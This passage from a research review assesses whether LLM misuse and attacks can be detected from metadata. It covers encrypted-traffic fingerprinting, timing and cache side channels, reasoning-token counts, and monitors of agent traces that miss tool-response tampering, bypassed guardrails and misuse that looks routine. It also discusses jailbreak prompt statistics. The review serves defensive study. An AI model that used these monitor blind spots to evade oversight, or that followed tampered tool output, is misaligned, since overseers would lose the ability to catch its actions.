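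Accuracy was still 66.5% and 78.0%, respectively, when the observer saw the traffic of just one agent. Without size-based features it was 54.0% and 58.7%, so the order and timing of the steps reveal a good deal on their own. But the classifier depended heavily on how the team was organised, and accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained it on one arrangement and tested it on the other.

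Six of the ten kinds of task each came from a different existing dataset, and tasks from one dataset tend to share a format and a typical length. Because the most useful features included the amount of data the agents sent to the model, the classifier may partly have recognised the dataset. A real contract review with different documents could then look quite different. None of the ten kinds of task was a form of misuse.

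Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, studied the traffic between individual users and 50 specialised agents. Their system, AgentPrint, identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866. It also distinguished five kinds of behaviour, such as image generation and web search, with 94.1% accuracy. The researchers designed their prompts to make each agent use its main functions, which made identification easier. They point out that an email-writing agent produces no distinctive traffic pattern when it answers a casual health question.

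They then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. With 12 occupational groups and three guesses allowed, they were right for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs with high exposure to language models, and 58.9% when they included all occupations. Three random guesses would be right 25% of the time if the groups were equally common. With the usage preferences of 49 real participants, accuracy was 69.1%. Accuracy rose as a user's history included more agents. The same approach might in principle reveal an account's unusual habits, but the study did not look for misuse.

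### What closed-world tests leave out

The benchmark's tests were closed-world: every recording belonged to a class the classifier had been trained on, and the classifier always assigned it to one of those classes. In the test of prompt categories, it would have labelled a request for a soup recipe as summarisation, code, mathematics, logic, technical explanation or an adversarial request. A usable detector also needs a "none of these" output, which would be the correct one for most real traffic.

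*Whisper Leak* was partly an open-world test, because its second class was meant to cover everything other than the target. However, that class contained only single questions from Quora, with no long conversations, pasted documents or code. AgentPrint ran a full open-world test, in which some traffic came from agents absent from the training data. The median F1 score for the known agents stayed above 0.80, compared with more than 0.85 in the closed-world test. That is a fairly small drop, although the unfamiliar traffic came from a limited collection of other agents.

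Pouryousef and colleagues also assumed that the observer could tell exactly where each conversation began and ended. They marked these boundaries using the recorded start and end times of each run, which a real eavesdropper would not have. On a home connection with several devices, or in an office where hundreds of people use the same service, the eavesdropper would first have to solve the separate problem of telling conversations apart, and any mistakes would carry over into the classification.

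All the traffic in *Whisper Leak* and the benchmark came from automated queries, so their classifiers may be less accurate on traffic from people. Researchers have found such a drop in website fingerprinting, an older field that tries to identify which site someone is visiting from encrypted traffic. In *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, every classifier trained only on scripted browsing scored under 10% on human browsing. Accuracy rose into the 80% range when the training data came from language models that imitated human behaviour. People vary more in how they browse than in how they wait for a chatbot's reply, so the drop might well be smaller for chat traffic. Nobody has published the equivalent test for the classifiers in *Whisper Leak* or the benchmark.

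Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, says that neither study has been tested on real traffic, and examines a different kind of metadata from real requests. Many services use a router, a component that sends each request to a cheap or an expensive model depending on its content. Chen tested whether a log of those choices would reveal what people ask about. After 20 requests, one router's choices separated users who often asked medical questions from users who never did with an AUROC of 0.71, below the target of 0.75 that Chen had set in advance. One choice between two models contains far less information than a sequence of packets, so this result does not directly measure how *Whisper Leak* would perform. The medical labels were also unreliable, with a precision of about 0.70 when an AI assistant checked them.

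Chen's data show how repeated prompts can inflate a result. In the confirmation set, 61% of the harassment requests repeated a prompt from the exploration set. With repeats included, the router sent harassment requests to the expensive model 32 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length, but the gap was 19 points on new prompts. Pouryousef and colleagues guarded against exact repeats by testing only on unseen prompts. McDonald and Bar Or held out whole phrasings, but the held-out questions were close paraphrases of the training questions.

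*Detecting Shadow AI* notes that an organisation using traffic analysis needs a place on the network to record from and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and that the analysis gives only a probabilistic answer.

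## Experiments on token counts, reasoning effort and response time

Token counts and response times carry far less detail than the packet patterns in the traffic experiments. Researchers have tested several of these coarse measurements separately and found that each correlates with something, but seldom with anything close to misuse. The best-known experiments date from 2024, and the services they tested have since changed.

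### Output length and total time

In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang and colleagues used the number of output tokens to infer the target language of a translation and a model's answer in a classification task. They assumed that the eavesdropper knew what task the service performed and could use the same service to collect examples.

For translation, they combined the token count with the sizes of the prompt and reply:

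token density = bytes in the reply / output tokens

length ratio = bytes in the reply / bytes in the prompt

Languages differ in how many bytes and tokens they use. The usual text encoding needs two bytes for a Russian letter and one for an English letter, and a model's vocabulary may split Korean into many more tokens than French. The researchers profiled 1,000 sentences per language, then guessed the target language from 50 translations by one user. With 9 to 12 possible languages, random guesses would be right about 8–11% of the time.

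| Translation model | Average precision with exact token counts | Average precision with response time |
|---|---|---|
| Tower | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| M2M100 | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| MBart50 | 80.6% | 81.3% |

Precision on Tower was 48.0% with a single translation instead of 50. The method recognised Chinese and Russian most easily but often confused related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese. Token density or length ratio alone gave about 70% precision on Tower, so the token count accounted for only part of the full method's result.

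The researchers measured response times between a client in Ohio and a server in Oregon. To correct for network delay, they subtracted the round-trip time of a ping (a tiny message that the other machine returns at once). The remaining time was almost proportional to the token count. On their own machines the correlation was at least 0.987, where 1 means a perfect straight line. But the server handled one request at a time, which a busy commercial service would not do.

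For classification, the model gave its answer and then explained it, and some answers came with longer explanations. For example, Gemma2-9B wrote more when it judged two arguments "not similar" than when it judged them "similar". For each task, the researchers set a threshold that rose with the length of the input, and predicted the answer from whether the output's token count was above or below it. Across 12 tasks with two possible answers, they were right 63–67% of the time on Gemma2-9B, compared with 50% for random guessing.

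Their higher figures, including 86.9% for GPT-4o on five tasks, depended on the service's prompt, which contained sample explanations that were longer for one answer than for the other, matching the model's existing tendency. When the samples reversed that difference in length, average success on Gemma2-9B fell to 55%. Asking for a 60-word explanation cut success on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9% on three of the most exposed tasks, but made no real difference on Gemma2-9B. An observer can therefore learn a good deal from a token count if they know the task and how the application words its prompt, but very little otherwise.

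Timing was much less reliable on GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's servers. The correlation between response time and token count was only 0.370, so differences in length accounted for about 14% of the variation in time (0.370 squared). Network delay varied by roughly 30%, but the time per token more than doubled at some moments, so most of the noise probably came from the servers. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by sending requests of their own every minute and taking the median of five recent readings. The estimate amounts to:

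output tokens ≈ (response time − time to first token) / time per token

With this correction they identified the answer 74.7% of the time. It helped most on the last of the five test days, when it raised the success rate by six points, and made little difference on days when the load was steady.

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested newer open-weight models, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on engineering problems and found that response time was almost proportional to the number of tokens. Turning on reasoning made some replies take more than ten times as long.

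Total time can also show whether a model refused, but only on some models. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attacker whose program shares a computer with somebody else's language model and detects how long each reply takes to generate. If the model refuses briefly and answers at length, a short duration suggests that the neighbour's prompt broke the model's rules. On Mistral-7B the signal was absent, because that model answered the prohibited prompts at full length. (Total time can reveal things about the model too: *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) uses it to estimate a hidden model's depth and size.)

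### Generation speed

Two replies with the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time to generate, depending on their content. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, traced this to speculative decoding and similar shortcuts. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model, which can only generate tokens one at a time, checks the draft in parallel. It accepts the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, and replaces that token.

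Suppose the small model takes 10 milliseconds to draft five tokens and the large model takes 40 to check them. In those 50 milliseconds, the reply grows by five tokens if the large model accepts them all, but by only one if it rejects the first. The small model drafts predictable text well, so that text is generated faster.

Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens from three releases of GPT-4 on easy and hard requests. The easy requests included counting from 1 to 100, and the hard ones included writing a program to check whether a number is prime. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. A January 2024 preview was about 10% faster on the easy requests than on the hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy requests as on the hard ones.

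These differences were enough to distinguish some encrypted conversations. On GPT-3.5, the researchers could tell "generate the first 50 numbers" from "generate 50 random numbers" with 94.7% accuracy. This test is artificial because an eavesdropper rarely knows that a user sent one of exactly two messages. In a more realistic test, the researchers distinguished medical questions from programming questions with 89.5–99.8% accuracy after several rounds of conversation, using five open-source speed-up methods.

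On ChatGPT's website, classifiers could tell the two topics apart from a single reply with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. Accuracy in distinguishing ten languages was 48–49%, compared with 10% for guessing. These classifiers used packet sizes as well as timing, so the results don't show how accurate timing alone would be. The topic test consisted of 40 questions sent 20 times each, and Carlini and Nasr don't say whether the classifier had seen the test questions in training.

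Timing patterns can go out of date quickly. A classifier trained on the first day gradually lost accuracy on GPT-4 over the following month. On GPT-3.5 it worked well for most of the month, then its accuracy suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. The patterns for two Claude models lasted the full month. Those were 2024 models, and an operator relying on such patterns today would have to keep retraining the classifier.

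Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, observed speculative decoding through packet sizes instead. When the large model accepts a draft, several tokens leave the server together and make a bigger packet. The series of packet sizes therefore shows where the small model drafted well. The researchers tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked, and compared their method with timing on a server more than 1,500 miles away:

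| Signal | No extra load | Simulated high load |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Delays between packets | 14.4% | 6.4% |
| Guessing | 2% | 2% |

A busy server takes longer over each round of drafting and checking, which changes the delays. It should still accept the same number of drafted tokens, because that number depends on the text and the two models. Heavy load should therefore affect sizes less than timing.

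The experiment is weaker evidence for ranking packet sizes above timing than the table suggests. Wei and colleagues simulated the load by drawing slower times from a statistical distribution and assumed that sizes would stay the same, so they did not measure the second 77.6%. Their method also combined packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other, and a real slowdown might change which packets were combined. Still, McDonald and Bar Or also got better results from sizes than from timing on most models, so the ranking seems sound.

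The 77.6% also depended on fairly predictable output. It fell to 24.0% when the researchers raised the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, from 0.3 to 1.0. In separate tests of three other speed-up methods, the researchers trained on one wording of each question and tested on another. The best results were 19–40%.

Users can also exploit speculative decoding. One system that Wei and colleagues tested drafts text by looking it up in a stored collection of conversations. When several tokens arrive at once, a user can infer that the collection contains them. The researchers recovered about 200,000 sequences this way in three hours. A provider that kept private data in such a collection would expose it to its customers.

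### Time to first token and shared caches

Caching can shorten the wait for the first token because a chat model processes each token using only the tokens before it. If the server has processed "The quick brown fox jumps", it can reuse the work on the first four words for "The quick brown fox runs", but none of the work for "A quick brown fox jumps", because the first word is different.

If customers share a cache, a fast reply may mean that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this effect in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, so an accidental match with a real customer's prompt was practically impossible. They then compared the response times of 250 requests that should have benefited from the cache with those of 250 that should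 not have.

The researchers detected prompt caching at eight providers and found that seven of them shared caches among all customers. The average precision for recognising cached prompts was mostly around 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing. OpenAI was among the seven because of its embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as OpenAI's documentation stated. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them, and OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper appeared.

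An attacker who already has a piece of text can use this signal to check whether someone else has used it in a prompt. If a company's confidential instructions had leaked, for example, a fast response could confirm that someone was using them, but not who. Gu and colleagues could not extract an unknown prompt one token at a time, because one extra cached token changed the response time too little and each test added the attacker's own guess to the cache, which interfered with later tests. They also found that the signal weakened as prompts got shorter and eventually disappeared.

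Yan and Zhang list several attacks in which other researchers reconstructed prompts on test servers. Gu and colleagues examined one of them, by Song and colleagues in 2024, and thought it unlikely to threaten real services. It ran without network delay, needed the cache cleared between measurements and took more than 200 measurements for each token.

A retest under heavier use suggests that the timing signal is fragile. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured the signal on a live server with real users, then added artificial requests. With only ordinary traffic, timing separated cached from uncached prompts with an AUROC of 0.650. This fell to 0.531, barely better than guessing, when artificial requests were running for about 61% of the measurement time, and recovered slightly to 0.574 under constant load. Most of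 the drop appeared with just two artificial users, and increasing the number to eight made no clear further difference.

The signal was weak from the start, perhaps because this server accepted at most 4,096 tokens, so the prompts were shorter than those of Gu and colleagues. On a larger system with two machines, the signal started much stronger but also collapsed under load. Tests with a different serving program were inconclusive, and Abu Bakar does not claim that heavy load protects anyone.

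Timing may matter less now because many services report the number of cached tokens directly. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined relays, which are companies or programs that pass many customers' requests to model providers. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic's own API separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. But a relay often sends everyone's requests through one account, so the provider treats the relay's customers as one. A customer can then send a prompt and learn from the reported cached-token count whether another customer recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

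Sun and colleagues ran five open-source relay programs, and all five allowed this with both OpenAI and Anthropic when customers shared an account. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, they found it for 12 of the 28 models tested, which accounted for 33.7% of the traffic considered. On one commercial route, they also recovered eight consecutive pieces of a secret they had planted, which Gu and colleagues had been unable to do with timing. An exact count distinguishes one guess from the next much more clearly than timing does.

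A cached opening is poor evidence of misuse because ordinary software often sends the same opening repeatedly. Sun and colleagues collected 17 public sets of instructions from the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were over 1,024 tokens long. A programmer using such a tool may send the same long opening hundreds of times a day.

### What reasoning-token counts track

Of these measurements, the number of reasoning tokens seems the most likely to be informative about a request, since it reflects how much work the model did. On average, models use more of them on harder problems. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several kinds of thinking, found that total token use grew roughly exponentially with difficulty and that nearly every model reasoned for longer on the harder problems.

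Token counts sometimes track human effort too. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared models' reasoning tokens with the time people took to answer the same questions, which required choosing the most plausible explanation for something. People took longer on longer questions, with a correlation of 0.669, so the researchers removed the effect of length from both measurements. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the correlation between tokens and human time remained highly significant.

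*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports a similar pattern in arithmetic. People take longer to do sums that involve carrying a digit, at least when the sums are written in numerals, and GPT-OSS-120B used more tokens on such sums at low, medium and high effort settings. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B matched this pattern less closely.

*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used invented words that look like real ones. OpenAI's o4-mini used more reasoning tokens on items that took people longer, but the results across models did not support a general match between reasoning token counts and human effort. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models tend to reason too long about simple problems and too little about hard ones.

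The survey and the benchmark can both be right, because *GIM* averaged each problem's token use over many models and settings, which smooths out much of the erratic variation. Someone looking at a usage record has one count from one model, and that count also depends on the customer's effort setting. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up 76.7% of GPT-5.5's costs on a set of science questions at high effort and 85.5% at the next level up. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reports that counts also vary drastically with the subject and style of the prompt. A high count on a single request is therefore only weak evidence that the request was hard.

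### Reasoning effort and misuse

No public study appears to have tested whether reasoning-token counts can distinguish misuse from ordinary use. The closest evidence comes from research on attacks against the models themselves.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes an attack that makes a model easier to mislead by getting it to reason less. The researchers point out that a monitor could flag an unusually small amount of reasoning. However, most of the other attacks they tried did not change the amount significantly, and some increased it. Such a monitor would miss those attacks and might also flag easy questions. The paper does not measure how often these false alarms would occur.

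The case for monitoring token counts is stronger when excessive computation is itself the harm. *OverThink* (2025) studies attacks that insert a distracting problem into material the model reads, which makes the model slow and expensive to run. Even for these attacks, the suggested detection method is to read the reasoning. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested predicting the length of the reasoning before it began, using 100 ordinary questions and 100 altered to cause this kind of overthinking, and found the approach promising. Such a detector finds wasted computation, so it would miss someone using the model normally to write malware.

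Harmful requests also don't share a typical reasoning length. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), researchers trained a model to adjust its reasoning to the request. It refused one hate speech request in 245 tokens, but took 593 to respond to someone who wanted to remove a car's driver-assistance system, a request that could be legitimate. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) associates successful attacks with unusually long reasoning. Based on these results, an analyst would look for low token counts to find requests like the hate speech one, and high counts to find successful attacks.

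The content of a model's reasoning may be more informative than its length. *RAPO* (2026) found that a small Qwen model devoted a larger share of its reasoning to safety when it refused a harmful request than when an attack succeeded. But measuring that share requires reading the reasoning, and a provider that can read it has little need for the token count.

A high reasoning-token count may not mean that a model is hesitating over whether to help. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) used the internal state of four open-weight models at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. They did not test length as a signal, but if the model has mostly decided by then, the remaining tokens probably reflect something other than hesitation.

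The more basic problem is that a request's difficulty does not indicate the user's intent. If a toxicologist and a poisoner send the same question to the same model with the same settings, the reasoning token counts will differ only by chance. Writing a convincing phishing email is easy for a current model, while checking a mathematical proof may take tens of thousands of tokens. The OpenAI researchers found a related problem with the text itself. When their automated attacker removed the obvious malicious purpose from a request, the model's answer might no longer break any policy, even though it was still relevant to the original aim.

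Misuse could still be statistically linked to high token counts. If the people who misused a service usually gave it harder work than its other customers did, they would have high counts more often. But the link would depend on who the other customers were. On a service popular with mathematicians, high counts could easily be more common among the other customers.

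## Experiments that look for attacks in metadata alone

Few researchers have tested metadata directly against labelled attacks. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers to sort the sessions of language model agents into benign and attacked. Some classifiers had only metadata, and others had the text that passed between the agent and its tools. On the main dataset, the classifiers with only metadata reached an AUROC of 0.640, where 0.5 is random guessing, and those with the text reached 0.89 or more.

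### Tool-call sessions with and without their text

The agents in this study used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a model to call outside tools such as file systems, databases and web services. Each call consists of a tool name, arguments (such as which file to open) and the tool's response. In an attacked session, someone has changed the arguments, the response or both. For example, a compromised tool might return "false" where a safety check should have returned "true". The user is normally the victim, so the experiment is about attacks on agents and provides little evidence about customers who misuse them.

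The metadata for each call consisted of the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments. A hash is a number calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same number, and a slightly different text usually gives an unrelated one, so matching hashes show that two calls probably had the same arguments without showing what they were. Zavrak's metadata did not include timing, the model's token counts or the account's history, so a provider that used all its records might do better.

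The metadata classifier also had some information drawn from the text of the calls. Zavrak represented each session as a network of calls, with links between consecutive calls and between calls where text from one response reappeared in a later call's arguments. Finding reappearing text requires reading the responses and arguments.

For the content version, a small language model turned the arguments and responses into lists of numbers representing their meaning. Zavrak used two existing datasets and a third that combined them with further benign sessions:

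| Dataset | Benign sessions | Attacked sessions | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | 605 | 3,797 | 86% |
| ATBench | 502 | 497 | 50% |
| Combined | 1,939 | 4,294 | 69% |

RAS-Eval, the main dataset, has 80 tasks in five areas, including calendars, file management and web search. It contains more attacks than benign examples, the reverse of what would be found in any real service, but this doesn't affect the AUROC.

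| What the classifier used on RAS-Eval | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Metadata, neural network | 0.640 |
| Metadata, neural network first trained on benign sessions without labels | 0.510 |
| Content, four neural networks | 0.891–0.917 |
| Content, decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.975 |

Zavrak explains that these attacks change the meaning of a session but not its structure. An agent that fetches a document calls the same tool whether it asks for the right document or one that an attacker has substituted, and the response may well have a similar length. The hash changes, but this is informative only to someone who knows what it should have been.

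This is convincing for RAS-Eval, partly because the dataset's attacks replace arguments and responses, which left little room for the structure to change. An attack that made the agent call an extra tool would be more visible. Zavrak's example of an attack is a session in which the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails it to someone. If the user hadn't asked for an email, the list of tools would be a clue, although many people ask agents to email files.

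The figure of 0.640 is also quite uncertain. It is the average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.106, and each run tested the classifier on only about 16 tasks. Zavrak writes that metadata levels off around 0.64 regardless of the classifier's architecture, but the paper compares architectures using content features only. Decision trees did best on content and might also score above 0.640 on metadata, but the paper gives no result for that combination.

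The advantage of content over metadata may also be overstated. The benign sessions came from eight models, while every attack in RAS-Eval targeted GLM-4-Flash. Zavrak acknowledges that a classifier that reads the text could have learned to recognise that model's style. On ATBench, where sessions are shorter and the attacks subtler, the content classifiers scored between 0.73 and 0.78. There is no metadata result for ATBench, so the direct comparison depends on one dataset. Even on RAS-Eval, in the one run with results broken down by attack type, the content classifier caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and responses but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone.

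### How shared tasks raised the metadata score

The metadata score of 0.640 comes from a test in which no task appeared in both the training and test sessions. When Zavrak divided the sessions at random, the score rose to 0.898 with the same model, features and attacks.

RAS-Eval averages 55 sessions per task. If a random 70% of all sessions go into the training set, the classifier trains on dozens of examples of nearly every task in the test set. Each task tends to use its own set of tools. Zavrak concludes that the classifier learned to recognise the tasks and the labels their sessions usually had, without learning what an attack looks like.

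The hash probably made this easier. Suppose a task is to set an alarm for seven o'clock, and it always produces the same arguments, with the hash 4,182, when nobody interferes. The training set would contain several benign sessions with that hash and many attacked sessions with other hashes, so the classifier could label a test session with 4,182 as benign and usually be right. What it learned about that hash would not help with a different task, such as renaming a file.

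| Features | AUROC on new tasks | AUROC on shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

On new tasks, the metadata classifier lost nearly two-thirds of its apparent advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, while the content classifier lost about a fifth.

A score from shared tasks can be useful to a company whose agent does the same 80 jobs every day. Such a company might reasonably want a detector trained on those jobs, provided it has examples of attacks on them. A provider that serves the public sees new tasks all the time, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

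A researcher who had tried only the random split would have reported 0.898, and readers would have concluded that metadata works fairly well. The same could be true of other published scores for attack detectors, and a reader can't tell from the score itself. The paper has to say what the training and test sets had in common. (The traffic benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues kept its test prompts, adversarial ones included, out of training.)

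*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides independent evidence that the problem is common. It studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a model's internal state, using 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. A classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when every collection was represented in both training and testing, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

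Many of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the collection. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. Several standard corrections, including reweighting the data, failed to close the gap. Fomin's classifiers used much richer information than metadata, but a detector that uses only lengths could rely on the same shortcut. If the malicious prompts in a test come from one website and the harmless ones from a collection of office emails, a difference in length may only reflect the two sources.

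### Attacks and failures in execution traces

An execution trace is a log of the steps a program took, usually with the time, duration and outcome of each. Traces of agents contain a lot of metadata, and several researchers have tried to detect problems from them. Their results vary widely, partly because they looked for different problems.

The study closest to attack detection is Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, published in January 2026. Del Rosario fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on about 81,000 examples, including 35,000 synthetic traces of agents at work. The aim was to find attacks in which each step looks innocent and only the sequence is harmful. The model then classified 30 new traces, half of them malicious:

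| | Labelled malicious | Labelled suspicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 malicious traces | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 benign traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The paper reports a false positive rate of 66.7% because the model labelled ten of the 15 benign traces malicious. The full result is worse, because the model never labelled a trace benign. It was also slightly more likely to call a trace malicious when the trace was benign than when it was malicious. With only 15 benign traces, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%, but even at the low end the model would be unusable unless a person checked every alert.

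Del Rosario blames the training data, roughly 90% of which was attack-related. Revising the prompt to include examples and a statement that most business workflows are harmless changed none of the summary figures. Del Rosario proposes retraining the model on equal numbers of benign and malicious traces.

The traces included the arguments of each call, so this did not test metadata alone. (Zavrak's table of earlier work mistakenly lists the detector as a decision-tree classifier.) The model mistook a routine job for data theft when an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. A real theft could follow the same sequence of reading, packaging and sending data. The two differ in which data the agent read and who received it, and a trace without arguments would not contain either.

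*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a far better result, up to 98% accuracy, from 16 features that are mostly metadata, such as token counts, delays and the number of steps. But the study looked for runs that had gone wrong rather than attacks, and it defined "wrong" largely in terms of the trace itself. A run counted as anomalous if it contained an error, called any agent or tool more than once, or left the path that an expert had expected. The most useful features included the number of tool calls and the total number of steps. Calling a tool twice increases the number of tool calls, so the classifier was partly relearning the rule used to label the runs.

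The score may also have been raised by overlap between the prompts used for training and testing. The larger of the two datasets combined 525 user prompts with three sets of instructions and three models, for nine runs per prompt and 4,725 in total. Pathak and colleagues report a total of 4,275, but their counts of normal and anomalous runs add up to 4,725. They don't say whether they kept all the runs of a prompt together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, most test prompts would also have appeared in training.

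In August 2026, Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors on 2,823 runs by live agents. The main monitor learns from healthy runs what the next step usually looks like, and raises an alarm when its prediction errors build up. Its basic version receives 43 numbers at each step, from three sources:

- **Content:** 32 numbers that summarise the text of the step's output.
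- **Uncertainty:** four numbers based on how improbable the model found its own tokens.
- **Action metadata:** the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output, and whether it produced an error.

Only the last group, seven of the 43 numbers, is metadata in the sense used here. Dubey left the time measurements out of the released version because they depend on the machine. Removing the uncertainty numbers made no difference in the tests that did so. The paper reports no result for the action metadata alone, so its scores don't show how well metadata works without content.

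The monitor was best at catching failures that change what the agent does. It detected between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. Receiving a wrong document is similar to the attacks in RAS-Eval, because the agent carries on as usual with bad information.

The monitor's baseline for normal behaviour did not carry over from one model to another. When calibrated on Qwen2.5-7B and applied to Llama-3.1-8B, with the same tasks and tools, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama, its AUROC was 0.885. A company with one agent can recalibrate whenever it changes the model, but a provider with many thousands of customers would need a separate baseline for each kind of agent they run. Those customers can also change their agents without telling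 the provider.

In one comparison, even a well-calibrated monitor caught only 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). Simple checks, such as re-adding the figures to verify the agent's total, caught 60% with no false alarms, but they require access to the content of the run.

Dubey also applied the monitor to ATBench, one of Zavrak's datasets, whose labels concern safety. Its AUROC on the 604 longer sessions was 0.779, close to that of Zavrak's content classifiers on nearly the whole dataset. The monitor caught 51% of sessions in which the agent used more access than it should have, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information. These results are some evidence that unsafe behaviour can produce unusual activity, at least when it consists of unusual actions. But the monitor missed 69% of the unsafe sessions, even though it had a summary of the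 text as well as the metadata.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap between a failure and a policy violation most clearly. The researchers introduced ten types of fault into five multi-agent systems and asked language models to identify the fault from the trace. The best model named the right type 24.8% of the time. Several of the faults leave an obvious mark in the metadata, such as an error code, the same call three times in a row, or a 15-second delay. Timing could still be misleading. When the researchers added the 15-second delay to a message between two agents, the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the receiving agent's own work varied in length between runs.

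One of the ten faults was a bypassed guardrail, in which a safety check recorded "pass" for a request it should have blocked. The models almost never identified this fault from a single trace, and giving them a fault-free run of the same input for comparison did not solve the problem. A passing check looks normal, so an analyst has to read the request and know that the policy forbids it to see the fault.

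Most deliberate misuse would also not trigger a failure monitor. If an agent writes and sends a thousand fraudulent emails without an error or a repeated step, the monitor would classify the run as healthy, but it would flag an agent that gets stuck in a loop while booking a train ticket. An investigator would therefore get many alerts about broken software, and would find misuse mainly when the misuser was also doing something badly or unusually.

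### The length of jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt is written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the average for the ordinary prompts.

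Average lengths alone don't establish that length is a useful signal, because they don't show how much the lengths of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts overlap. Among the 11 largest families of jailbreaks, average length ranged from 328 to 1,122 tokens. Ordinary prompts averaged about 370 tokens, so at least one family of jailbreaks was shorter on average than ordinary prompts.

The effect of the overlap is easy to calculate under an assumption about the spread. Suppose that the lengths in each group follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same spread σ in both groups. Then

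AUROC = Φ(ln 1.5 / (σ × √2))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If σ is 0.8, about two-thirds of the prompts in each group are between 0.45 and 2.2 times the group's median length, which seems a modest spread for prompts. The AUROC is then 0.64. (It is a coincidence that this equals Zavrak's figure.) A threshold low enough to catch half the jailbreaks would also flag 31% of the ordinary prompts. In the collection of Shen and colleagues, that would be about 700 correct alerts and 4,200 false ones, even though jailbreaks made up 9% of the prompts, presumably a much higher share than on a normal service.

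The 1.5 ratio is hard to apply elsewhere because of the comparison group. The ordinary prompts were ones that people had thought worth publishing, and many were elaborate instructions for playing a character. Most everyday questions are shorter, so jailbreaks would stand out more among them. However, a provider's input count covers more than the user's message, and a pasted document alone can easily exceed 555 tokens.

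The average jailbreak prompt also grew longer over the year of the study, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of its models with stronger safeguards. People seem to have written longer prompts when short ones stopped working. A length threshold set in January would have needed adjusting by the summer, and figures from 2023 are a poor guide to the prompts in use now.

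### Resellers that misstate which model they sell

Customers can also use metadata to check whether a seller is delivering the model it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined services they call shadow APIs, which resell access to well-known models without saying where the access comes from, often in countries where the official provider does not operate. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, then tested eight models at each of three resellers.

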